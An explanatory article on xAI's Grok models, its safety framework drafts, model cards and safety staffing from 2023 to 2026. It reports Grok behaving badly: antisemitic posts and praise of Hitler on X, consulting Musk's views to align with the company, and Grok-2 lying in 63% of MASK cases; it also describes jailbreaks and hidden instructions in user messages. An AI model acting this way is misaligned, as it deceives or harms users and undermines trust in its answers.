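# xAI's safety staffing and the release of Grok models, 2023 to 2026

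## What xAI is and what safety reports and safety teams do

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that develops Grok, a family of AI models that most people know as a chatbot. Elon Musk, who also runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, founded it with 11 researchers in March 2023. Since 2024 critics, among them researchers at rival companies, have accused xAI of releasing powerful models with little or no published safety testing and with very few staff working on safety. Musk's own views gave the criticism an edge. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, pointed out that Musk had called AI an existential threat since 2014 and had campaigned for stricter regulation.

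### The company and its models

xAI started out as a Nevada public-benefit corporation, a form of company that commits itself to a public purpose alongside profit, and had dropped that status by May 2024. Two mergers then joined it to Musk's other businesses. On 28 March 2025 xAI acquired X, the social network that used to be Twitter, and on 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI. Both dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before it sold shares to the public. By the end of March 2026 all 11 founding researchers had left, and in April Michael Nicolls, an executive from SpaceX's satellite internet business, became xAI's president.

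xAI changed its name to SpaceXAI in July 2026, and on 4 October Musk posted that it would become SpaceXSI, following President Donald Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). Its full name is now SpaceX Super Intelligence. It is the same business under all these names, and the company and its critics called it xAI for most of the dispute.

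People can use Grok through its own website and apps, in Tesla cars, and through a paid interface for programmers. Unlike most chatbots, Grok is also tied to a social network, X. Users can call on it in a public thread, where its answer appears as a post. X also supplies Grok with fresh material, which is why SpaceX describes X as a "distribution and data engine" for its AI business. In the May 2026 version of its prospectus, SpaceX counted about 550 million monthly users across X and Grok, of whom about 117 million used Grok's AI features. A harmful answer in a public thread can therefore reach a large audience within minutes, rather than the one person in a private chat.

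xAI released the first Grok in November 2023, Grok-2 in August 2024, Grok 3 in February 2025, Grok 4 in July 2025 and Grok 4.1 that November. In 2026 it brought out versions 4.20, 4.3, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 between February and September, and on 10 November Musk said that Grok 4.8 had entered a late stage of training, as EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) reported.

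Recent versions of Grok are frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models close to the most capable of their time. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.6* (2026) reports a score of 61 on an index that combines nine benchmarks, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one point behind Anthropic's Fable 5. This matters for the safety dispute because a frontier model might give substantial help to someone who wants to build a weapon, while a weak model cannot, even if it answers every question. AI companies developed most of their safety reporting with frontier models in mind.

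### Model cards

A model card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report the model's capabilities, the safety tests and their results. Some companies call it a system card. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the format in 2019 as a short data sheet, and companies have since expanded it into reports that can be as long as a book.

At the end of 2025, no authoritative standard set out what a card must contain. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) drew up a checklist from European Union rules, an academic transparency index and existing cards, which gives a fair idea of what a full card includes. The ordinary entries cover the model's version, design, training data and intended uses. The safety entries carry almost half the weight. One group covers severe or social risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help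 with cyberattacks, manipulation, harm to children, and loss of privacy. Another covers behaviour, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, makes things up, deceives or flatters the user, and how well it withstands jailbreaks, which are prompts that users write to get around its restrictions.

Cards from the leading companies differ a good deal in what they cover. Mamirov and colleagues found that xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals, resistance to hostile prompts, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model's data and training. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered outside testing and biological risk in more depth. Anthropic's card for Claude 4.5 was the most detailed of the five cards the researchers compared, and included sections on how the model behaves when it acts on its own.

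Most readers of these cards are professionals. Regulators use the cards to judge whether evidence supports a company's safety claims, and hospitals, schools and public agencies need them to decide whether a model suits their purposes. Outside researchers can check a test's method, and spot flaws that the company's staff missed, only if the company describes what it did.

### Dangerous capability evaluations and safety frameworks

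The results of dangerous capability evaluations are the part of a card most relevant to severe harm. These evaluations test whether a model could give real help with something like a biological weapon or a cyberattack. Many leading companies have committed to running them regularly, according to *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), which proposed a standard for reporting the results.

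One widely used example is the Virology Capabilities Test, developed by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, which asks a model to troubleshoot laboratory work. A question describes an experiment that has gone wrong and offers several statements about the cause or the fix, and the model has to pick the correct ones. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions and left out openly hazardous material. Troubleshooting is a good subject for a test because people usually learn it in the laboratory, from experience and colleagues, so a model that can do it may supply what an untrained person lacks. The test measures only knowledge. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the score does not show "end-to-end biological misuse capability". A person with good advice still needs materials, equipment and skill.

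Small choices in such a test can change the result. OpenAI gave its o3 model an easier form of the virology test, with one correct answer per question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models on the harder form, which requires every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) uses this case to show why a bare score is hard to interpret. The easier version had probably reached its ceiling and so hid a real gain in dangerous knowledge.

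A score also has to be compared with something, usually the scores of human experts. If a model does clearly worse than experts, the developer has some grounds for ruling the risk out, but developers are losing that argument. *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores between 48.3% and 61% for 13 recent models on a related test about human pathogens, against 31% for experts. The comparison is loose because each expert answered only questions from their own specialty, but the gap is wide. Once every model in a comparison beats the experts, a developer can no longer cite a low score and has to base its case for release more on safeguards.

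Safeguards are measures that stop a model from producing harmful output, such as trained refusals and filters on requests and answers. A model that refuses a virology question on a test scores no points on it, even if it knows the answer. McCaslin and colleagues warned that testing only the version with safeguards on may therefore make a model look less dangerous than it would be in the hands of someone with a working jailbreak. A careful developer tests the model without its safeguards, to learn what it could do, and also tests the finished product, to learn how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

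A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for, what results would require action, and what action it would take. In May 2024, xAI joined other companies at a summit in Seoul in promising to publish one, and it calls its own a Risk Management Framework. Unlike a model card, which describes one model, a framework applies to every model the company builds. It should exist before the test results come in, because otherwise the company can decide afterward that any score is acceptable. Its central element is the risk threshold, a test result that the company treats as the limit of acceptable risk. For example, if a company commits to adding a filter for biology questions when a model matches human experts on a virology test, outsiders can compare the score in the model card with that threshold and see whether the company kept its word.

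Even the better reports have gaps. Reed and colleagues examined the model cards for three models from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chosen because they were among the most detailed at the time. None of the companies explained what evidence would have overturned its conclusion about its model's chemical and biological capabilities, or included a sample question from the tests. A fair assessment of xAI therefore compares it with competitors whose own reporting was incomplete.

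### What a safety team does

A safety team is the staff whose main job is to find and reduce severe harms from a model. They run the tests, build the safeguards and hold the company to its thresholds. Companies divide this work differently, but the tasks are much the same.

Before a release, the team runs the dangerous capability evaluations and searches by hand for jailbreaks, prompts that draw out forbidden answers. To train refusals, staff collect harmful requests and pair them with the refusals they want, then add harmless requests that look similar, so that the model does not turn away a nurse who asks about a lethal dose. They train the model on both kinds, test it again and fix what still fails. Filters, usually smaller, separate models, check the user's request, the main model's answer or both, and block what they recognise as dangerous. They can catch a harmful answer even after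 a jailbreak has worked on the main model. Finally, the team compares the results with the safety framework and advises management to release the model, restrict it or wait. Management makes the decision and may reject the advice even when the team has done excellent work.

After the release, staff monitor how people use the model. They look for new jailbreaks, which users find and share quickly. They also update the filters, cut off accounts that abuse the model, and investigate when something goes wrong. What they learn goes into training the next version.

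Companies often have little time for all this work. McCaslin and colleagues wrote that companies produce their model reports on "aggressive commercial schedules", with several in-house teams or outside evaluators working under pressure that makes mistakes more likely. xAI released Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 on 8 July, 12 August and 21 September 2026. Each new version can answer requests that the last one refused, or have knowledge that it lacked, so in principle each needs a fresh round of tests. A handful of people can run automated benchmarks every six weeks, but it is much harder for them to also attack the model by hand, improve the filters and watch the traffic.

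A safety team's work is easy to confuse with content moderation and long-term alignment research. Content moderators decide which posts may stay on a social network and which accounts to suspend. xAI has owned X since 2025, so it employs moderators as well. They can delete an offensive post that Grok makes on X, but preventing the next one requires a change to the model, its filters or its standing instructions. Counting moderators as safety staff would make the safety team look far larger than it is. Long-term alignment researchers study how to make future systems, perhaps much more capable than people, reliably pursue the goals their developers intend. Some of their results improve current models, but a company could employ many such researchers and still have nobody checking its next release.

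### Three separate claims

Critics have claimed that xAI released models without publishing a safety report, that it had very few safety staff, and that its models had weak safeguards. These claims are easily confused but require different evidence. Anyone can check whether a report was on the company's website on the day a model was released. The size of the safety team is harder to establish because outsiders depend on the company or on people who worked there. Researchers can test safeguards by sending a model several hundred harmful requests and counting how many it answers.

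xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, but that does not prove it skipped safety testing. Nolan reported that Dan Hendrycks, an xAI adviser and a director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, denied that the company had done no safety testing and said it had run dangerous capability evaluations, but gave no results. If he was right, xAI tested the model without publishing the results, so outsiders could not judge the quality of the tests. That is a serious complaint, but a different one from having run no tests. The same caution applies to image and video generators. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026), which includes an audit of the public documents for 14 of them, lists xAI's Grok Imagine among several popular tools with no card and warns against treating missing documents as proof of missing safeguards.

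A company can also be open about safeguards that are weak. Its model card might report, accurately and in full, that its filter misses four out of ten requests for help with a weapon. Many real cards are less candid. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026), which concerns models that anyone can download, describes safety sections that warn of possible harmful content without explaining how the developer tested for it or where the model failed. Mamirov and colleagues placed xAI among the best providers for documentation, at about 80% on their checklist, but they got the scores by having three language models vote on how fully public documents covered each item. They did not test whether Grok could be made to give harmful answers.

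The number of safety staff doesn't answer either of the other two questions. A small team might buy a good filter and hire outside evaluators, while management might consistently overrule a large team. But the three claims do support each other to some extent. Thorough documentation takes dedicated staff, so a staff shortage could explain a missing model card, and a missing card makes limited testing harder to notice. Evidence for one claim is therefore a reason to investigate the others, but it is far from proof of them.

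The answers can also change from one model to the next. When Grok 4.7 came out, the company announced new safeguards and record scores on two benchmarks that measure how well a model blocks malicious requests in biology and cybersecurity, according to Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*. Those scores are evidence about one model's safeguards in September 2026. They don't show how many people built those safeguards or how well earlier versions blocked such requests.

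## Promises and early releases, 2023 to June 2025

### Truth-seeking as a safety plan

In March 2023, the month he founded xAI, Musk signed an open letter asking AI developers to pause work for six months on any system more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. The letter came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. When Musk presented xAI to the public that July, in an audio discussion on Twitter, he said he would still pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause did not seem realistic. He also said he had hesitated to enter the field because the power of such a system worried him.

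Musk's answer was to build a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI. Scott Alexander quoted and criticised his reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk argued, roughly, that an AI that wants above all to understand the universe would value whatever is interesting. It would therefore want humanity to continue, because a world with people is more interesting than one without them, as Earth is more interesting than Mars. Musk preferred this to programming morality into the system, because someone would then have to decide whose morality to use. He also feared that an AI with a built-in idea of good could flip to the opposite.

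Alexander sympathized with the plan's aims and shared the concern about giving an AI one group's morality, but thought the plan would fail. He argued that scientists' interest in fruit flies rarely benefits the flies. A curious AI might want to observe human suffering as well as happiness, or might lose interest in people once it had learned enough about them. It might also find that studying simulated people takes fewer resources than studying real ones.

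Alexander's other objection, which applies to every AI company, is that nobody knows how to give an AI a particular goal and be sure it has taken hold. Developers reward behaviour that looks curious, but many different goals produce that behaviour. An AI that had instead learned to seek mathematical complexity would prefer humans to moon rocks throughout its training, and nobody would notice that it would prefer random noise to humans. An AI that follows orders can at least be told to stop, whereas one that pursues its own curiosity has no reason to obey. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, makes a similar case. Its online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, adds that happy, free people are not an efficient way to produce truths.

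Musk's argument concerned a future superintelligence, but by early 2025 he was using the same phrase to describe Grok's willingness to answer questions that other chatbots refused. The two ideas have little to do with each other. A correct answer to a question about making a nerve agent is truthful, but its truthfulness doesn't make it any safer.

Startups Magazine reported at xAI's launch that Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety was advising the company. He could suggest which risks to test for, but he also had another organisation to run, and an outside adviser cannot replace a safety team.

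### Voluntary commitments

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to voluntary commitments with the White House. They promised new security testing and public reports on their systems' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023). Nolan noted that xAI did not publicly agree to the commitments.

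xAI's absence from the signatories had limited significance, because the company had been announced only days earlier and had no model to report on. The commitments were also narrow. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that where they mentioned particular systems, they referred to models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". By xAI's own figures, its first model trailed GPT-4 on all four of the standard benchmarks it reported, so signing would probably not have obliged the company to publish anything about that model.

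In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records that xAI was one of ten companies whose leaders joined governments there in recognising the importance of working together on safety testing. Musk attended, and two sources quoted in Inquirer's *At UK’s AI Summit developers and govts agree on testing* recalled him telling other guests that governments should not rush to pass AI laws. He argued that companies were better placed to find the problems and could share their findings with lawmakers, an arrangement that depends on companies publishing what they find.

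xAI made its first specific promises on 21 May 2024, when it and 15 other companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the summit in Seoul. The full text is in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company had to publish a safety framework for severe risks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. It had to set risk thresholds, explain how it had chosen them and give specific examples of intolerable risk. It also had to describe what it would do if a model reached a threshold. If no safeguard could bring the risk back down, the company promised not to develop or release the model at all.

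Other parts of the Seoul commitments had no separate deadline. Companies agreed to assess the risks of a frontier model before releasing it, to have people inside and outside the company probe it for weaknesses, and to report publicly on its capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. They also agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources" to the work. That clause is the closest the commitments come to a rule on safety staffing, but it does not specify a number of staff.

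The commitments are voluntary, and they allow a company to withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the public benefit. These exceptions could justify keeping the questions of a virology test private, but it is much harder to see how they could justify publishing no test results.

### Grok-1, Grok-2 and Grok 3

xAI announced Grok on 3 November 2023, the day after the Bletchley summit ended. In xAI's *Announcing Grok* (2023) the company called it a very early beta, the best it could do with two months of training, and advertised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". On severe harm, xAI wrote only that it would "work towards developing reliable safeguards against catastrophic forms of malicious use". It listed some safety-related research aims as well, such as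 using AI tools to help people check a model's work, and making models harder to trick.

xAI published a model card for Grok-1, the model behind the chatbot, with five short entries on its design, intended uses, limitations, training data and evaluation. The card warns that Grok-1 can make things up and advises people to check its work. The evaluation entry mentions that early testers had tried the model, "including adversarial testing" (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), but doesn't describe what they tried or what they found. That month, the Center for AI Safety, Hendrycks's organisation, wrote in its newsletter issue *National Institutions for AI Safety* that xAI had released no information about the model's potential for misuse or its hazardous capabilities.

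For Grok-1 this gap probably did little harm, because people could already use GPT-4, which scored 86.4% on a broad test of academic knowledge on which Grok-1 scored 73%. xAI took a step that was harder to reverse on 17 March 2024, when it published Grok-1's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Grok-1 had 314 billion weights and was the largest language model anyone had made public, according to *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?* (Asif, Choi and colleagues, 2024). Anyone with enough computing power can run a model whose weights are public and train away its refusals, and the developer cannot take the model back. Tests for dangerous capabilities therefore matter most before a release of this kind.

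Grok-2, xAI's first major release after the Seoul summit, followed in August 2024. Its image generator ran on Flux, a model from the German start-up Black Forest Labs, and had light restrictions. Within days, users had posted many fake pictures on X of politicians and of cartoon characters in violent or degrading scenes, many of which competing tools would have refused to make. This was early evidence of weak safeguards on images, but it did not show whether the safeguards against help with weapons were also weak.

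xAI published no safety report for Grok-2. Nolan wrote in July 2025 that the versions of Grok before Grok 4 had also come out without publicly disclosed safety testing. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique from a site that tracks the safety practices of AI companies, likewise describes the card that xAI published in August 2025 as its first. On that count the Grok-1 page, with no safety results in it, doesn't qualify.

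The same was true of Grok 3, which xAI released on 17 February 2025, and by then the omission was more serious. Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, judged Grok 3's reasoning to be around the level of OpenAI's strongest models. The Seoul commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and Grok 3 was arguably one of them. Google and OpenAI both released models in 2025 before the accompanying cards were ready, but most leading developers published some safety information for their most powerful models.

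The public learned about Grok 3's safeguards by using it. It had an "Unhinged Mode", which xAI described as intentionally objectionable and offensive. Soon after the launch, users shared screenshots in which Grok answered that Musk and Donald Trump deserved the death penalty. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's co-founder and chief engineer, called this a "really terrible and bad failure", and the company patched it. Neither the mode nor the screenshots show whether Grok 3 could have helped someone make a weapon, and xAI had published no test results on that.

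### The draft framework

xAI did publish a safety framework by the Seoul deadline. xAI (2025) dated its draft Risk Management Framework 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. The eight-page document addresses malicious use and loss of control, meaning an AI system that acts against its developers' intentions and resists correction. On malicious use it concentrates on events that could cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks on critical infrastructure.

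xAI expected the draft, its first safety framework, to apply only to "future models not currently in development". Grok 3 came out a week later, so it was already in development and the draft did not require xAI to test it. The wording left it unclear whether the draft covered Grok 4, which followed in July.

The risk thresholds were placeholders. In the column where each limit belonged, xAI had written "X%" with an example beside it, and promised to choose the benchmarks and set the limits in a later version. The examples do at least show what the company was considering:

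| Benchmark | What it tests | Example limit | xAI's comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Practical virology laboratory skills | 15% | 22.1% for expert virologists; 35.4% for the best models |
| WMDP-Bio | Hazardous biological knowledge | 65% | 82.2% for GPT-4 |
| ProtocolQA | Repairing faulty laboratory protocols | 50% | 79% for human experts |
| BioLP-bench | Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | 20% | 38.4% for experts |
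| Cybench | Professional hacking challenges | 30% | 35% for the leading model in 2024 |
| WMDP-Cyber | Hazardous cybersecurity knowledge | 50% | 55.3% for GPT-4 |

These limits are low. Each is below the score that xAI gave for comparison, and existing models had already exceeded four of the six. But xAI seems to have meant to test Grok with its safeguards switched on, because it wrote that safeguards were adequate only if Grok's scores stayed within the limits. Testing this way can hide what a jailbroken model would do. AI Lab Watch called this approach confused. If a model has a dangerous capability, its safety depends on how well the safeguards withstand attack, and a score on a fixed set of questions reveals little about that.

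To assess the risk of loss of control, the draft relied partly on MASK, a benchmark that measures how often a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise says is true. In one test, the model plays a marketing assistant for the San Diego Zoo, and a tourist asks whether the zoo has living woolly mammoths. The testers also ask the model the same question neutrally. If the two answers conflict, the first counts as a lie. xAI's example limit was a lying rate below 50%. According to AI Lab Watch, Grok-2 lied in 63% of cases and was honest in 14%, so a model xAI already offered to the public would have exceeded that limit. The company acknowledged in the draft that its plans for evaluating and reducing loss of control were "not yet fully developed".

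Much of the rest described intentions. xAI would have internal and outside testers attack Grok, and would let employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. It might publish benchmark results when it released a major model. It intended to name a "risk owner" for each main area, such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The future tense suggests that nobody at xAI yet held those responsibilities under the framework in February 2025, which is consistent with the later complaints about staffing but does not prove them. xAI also reserved the option of releasing a model that exceeded one of the proposed limits if it judged that the benefits outweighed the risks.

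A second version, which xAI (2025) dated 20 February, is almost identical but adds another exception, allowing Grok to answer otherwise restricted requests if the information is already "readily and easily available, including by an internet search". This principle is reasonable for a single textbook fact but weaker for a weapon, because much of the difficulty lies in gathering scattered facts and combining them correctly, which a capable model can do for the user.

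xAI's draft met the deadline in the Seoul promise but not the requirement to set thresholds and explain them, which xAI put off to a later version. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the companies' documents with their promises and found that most of the 16 signatories, including xAI, Meta and Mistral, had not fulfilled every part, according to the Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025). Several of xAI's competitors, however, had adopted frameworks that already applied to their current models.

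xAI had promised an updated version within three months. Counting from the first draft, that meant 10 May 2025, and the second draft repeated the promise, which would move the date to 20 May at the latest. Both dates passed without a new version. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) still advised xAI to strengthen its "current draft safety framework". The finished document from xAI (2025) carries the date 20 August, more than three months late. The delay had a practical cost, because Grok 4 came out in the meantime, and outsiders had no final threshold against which to judge it.

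### Changes to the system prompt

While the framework was still a draft, two incidents raised a more basic question about who could change Grok's behaviour after release. Both involved the system prompt, the instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message. Developers can change this prompt without retraining the model, so editing one line can alter the answers that millions of people receive.

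In February 2025, days after Grok 3 launched, users found a line in the system prompt telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Babuschkin confirmed this and wrote that an employee, thinking it would help, had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". Babuschkin said that Musk had not been involved and that the company had reversed the change as soon as people pointed it out. He argued that "the system is working as it should" because users could read the prompt.

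He had a point about openness, since many companies keep their system prompts private and a change like this might have gone unnoticed there for much longer. But the explanation also shows that a single employee could rewrite a major chatbot's live instructions without approval, on a subject in which the company's owner had a personal interest. The employee's previous job has no bearing on that. Even a simple rule requiring a colleague to approve every change would probably have stopped it, and xAI should have caught the problem itself instead of leaving that to users.

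On 14 May, Grok began replying to unrelated posts on X, including ones about sport, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that white farmers there are the targets of an organised campaign of killing. The next day, xAI again blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, made in the early hours of 14 May, which directed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its normal review process and broken its policies. This time it gave no details about the person responsible.

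The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that anyone could follow the changes. It also promised checks to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems had missed. These measures suited the failure better than the February response had, because they dealt with the process and didn't depend on one employee's judgement.

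In July 2025, the software developer Simon Willison found that xAI's public record of Grok's instructions was incomplete. xAI had blamed a newer incident partly on a line in the instructions that did not appear anywhere in the published history. Staff were still updating the public copy by hand, and Willison urged the company to update it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

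## The release of Grok 4 and the complaints from rival researchers, July 2025

### The posts of 8 July

An incident on 8 July 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, exposed the gap in the company's published instructions. On 4 July Musk had announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that people should notice a difference in its answers, according to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025). Czopek (2025) reported for the fact-checking site PolitiFact that over the same weekend xAI added a line to Grok's public instructions telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect".

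On 8 July Grok's account on X began posting antisemitic replies. When a user asked it to identify the person in a screenshot, it named a "Cindy Steinberg", said she was celebrating the deaths of white children in the recent Texas floods, and suggested that her surname explained it. The Steinberg account appears to have been a fake, made with stolen and AI-generated photographs to provoke people. In other posts Grok praised Adolf Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler", after a villain in the video game *Wolfenstein 3D*, and wrote violent sexual fantasies about a real person.

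xAI deleted posts and stopped the account from replying in text, so that for a time it could answer only with pictures. The company's first statement, which Mowshowitz (2025), in *No Grok No*, reproduced, announced that xAI had "taken action to ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That wording suggests that no effective filter of this kind had been running before.

Some of the screenshots may be misleading. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, pointed out that users can include invisible instructions in a message to Grok, so a screenshot doesn't always show everything the user asked for. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that Grok brought up the Nazis unprompted in some cases, and xAI accepted responsibility.

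Late on 11 July xAI apologised and explained the cause in some detail. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code behind the X account had brought back old instructions that the company no longer meant to use. Staff noticed the bad replies the next morning and, after experimenting with the instructions, blamed three lines. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

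Those lines could do damage on a social network because Grok reads the earlier posts in a thread before it replies. If it has to match their tone, it may answer hateful posts with another hateful post, which it then reads before its next reply in the thread. xAI wrote that the lines had led Grok to ignore its "core values" to make its replies engaging, and to reinforce any hate speech already in the thread. The company removed the old code, restructured the system around it and published the new system prompt.

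The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. Less than two months earlier, after the "white genocide" replies, xAI had promised a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. Either the team was not yet in place or it took most of a day to stop a very visible failure. xAI's promise to publish Grok's instructions also did little good, because the public copy was incomplete. The incomplete copy led Willison at first to suspect the "politically incorrect" line, which was public.

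Musk gave other explanations. On 9 July he said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed a fault in the system prompt that let people manipulate it, according to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*. Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI Apologizes for Grok's Antisemitic Rants That Praised Hitler* (2025) quotes a post he wrote on 12 July, a day after xAI blamed its instructions to Grok. He said he had spent several hours trying to solve the problem by changing the system prompt, but that there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". He meant that the problem came partly from what the model had learned in training, which new instructions would not remove.

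There is evidence for both accounts. On 8 July people who used Grok privately, outside X, reported nothing unusual, which supports xAI's view that the X account's own instructions set the episode off. But the programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted, argued that a small change of instructions could not push other companies' models into racism and praise for Nazis, and Mowshowitz was confident that this was true of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Safety training is meant to hold even when somebody makes a mistake with the prompt, so if they were right, the old instructions triggered the episode but had such an effect because Grok's safety training was weak.

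### A frontier model without a model card

xAI released Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July, in an hour-long livestream. Earlier that day Linda Yaccarino had stepped down as chief executive of X, for reasons she did not specify. Musk called the new model "the smartest AI in the world", and it was available to users immediately, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). A subscription cost $30 a month. For $300, users also got Grok 4 Heavy, which sets several copies of the model to work on the same problem and compares their answers.

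The benchmark results were strong for the time:

| Benchmark | Grok 4 | Best rival in the comparison | Who ran the test on Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | 25.4% | 21.6% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 38.6% | 26.9% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | xAI |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 15.9% | 8.6% (Claude Opus 4) | xAI; ARC Prize Foundation confirmed it |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 73 | 70 (OpenAI o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Artificial Analysis |

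Grok 4 Heavy scored 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 questions in more than 100 fields, written by nearly 1,000 experts. ARC-AGI-2 uses abstract puzzles that people found easy but AI models found hard. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs ARC-AGI-2, checked xAI's result on puzzles the company had never had access to, the foundation's president told Scientific American for its article *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, ranked Grok 4 first on its index, which combines several benchmarks.

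Grok 4 did less well on other tests. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, it scored 12% to 14%, against 19% for OpenAI's smaller o4-mini. It came 66th on Yupp, a site where people compare models on their own everyday requests. In *Grok 4 Various Things*, Mowshowitz (2025) collected these results and concluded that xAI had trained the model heavily on tasks that resemble exam questions, so its scores overstated its usefulness. He still placed it in the same range as the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in its strongest areas. After trying it for a day, the forecaster Peter Wildeford found it neither better nor worse on average than Claude 4 or o3 and wrote that xAI now had a frontier model.

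That judgement matters more here than the exact ranking. Grok 3 was arguably strong enough to fall under the Seoul commitments, and there was little doubt that Grok 4 was, since xAI advertised it as the best in the world. Training Grok 4 also took more than ten times as much computing power as training the previous version, according to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*. Even if xAI had tested Grok 3 thoroughly, it therefore could not have assumed that the results applied to Grok 4.

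xAI published no model card with the release. Musk did talk about risk during the livestream. He said that making an AI smarter than humans was frightening and that it would probably turn out well. He had "somewhat reconciled" himself to the other possibility, he added, because he would at least like to be alive to see what happened.

### Searching for Musk's opinions

Within about a day, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes looked up what Musk thought before answering a controversial question. The data scientist Jeremy Howard asked it about Israel and the Palestinians and found that 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views. The news site TechCrunch then saw the same behaviour on several other divisive subjects, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025).

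Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this behaviour on his first attempt. He asked which side Grok supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict and told it to answer in one word. The reasoning Grok displayed included a search of X for Musk's posts on the subject, with the comment that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". It answered "Israel". Grok didn't do this consistently. For another user, it searched for its own earlier statements instead and answered "Palestine". When Willison asked which side "one" should support, Grok ran ordinary searches and produced a long comparison of the arguments.

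Willison found no instruction telling Grok to follow Musk's views, which was an obvious suspicion after an employee's addition in February of the line protecting Musk and Trump from criticism. The system prompt, which Grok repeated when he asked for it, instructed it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. He guessed that Grok searched for Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it had connected being built by xAI with Musk's ownership of the company. He thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended this.

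xAI confirmed most of that guess on 15 July. When a user asked "What do you think?", the company explained, the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, and then searched for what xAI or Musk might have said in order to "align itself with the company". Staff added a line to the system prompt requiring Grok's answers to come from its own independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

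The same statement also addressed a fault in which Grok 4 consistently replied "Hitler" when asked only for its surname. It has no surname, so it searched the web and found jokes and news stories about MechaHitler from the week before. Willison recorded that xAI responded by instructing Grok not to trust outside sources about its identity and to avoid searching for them. Staff later had to extend the instruction to cover cases where the user explicitly asked for a search.

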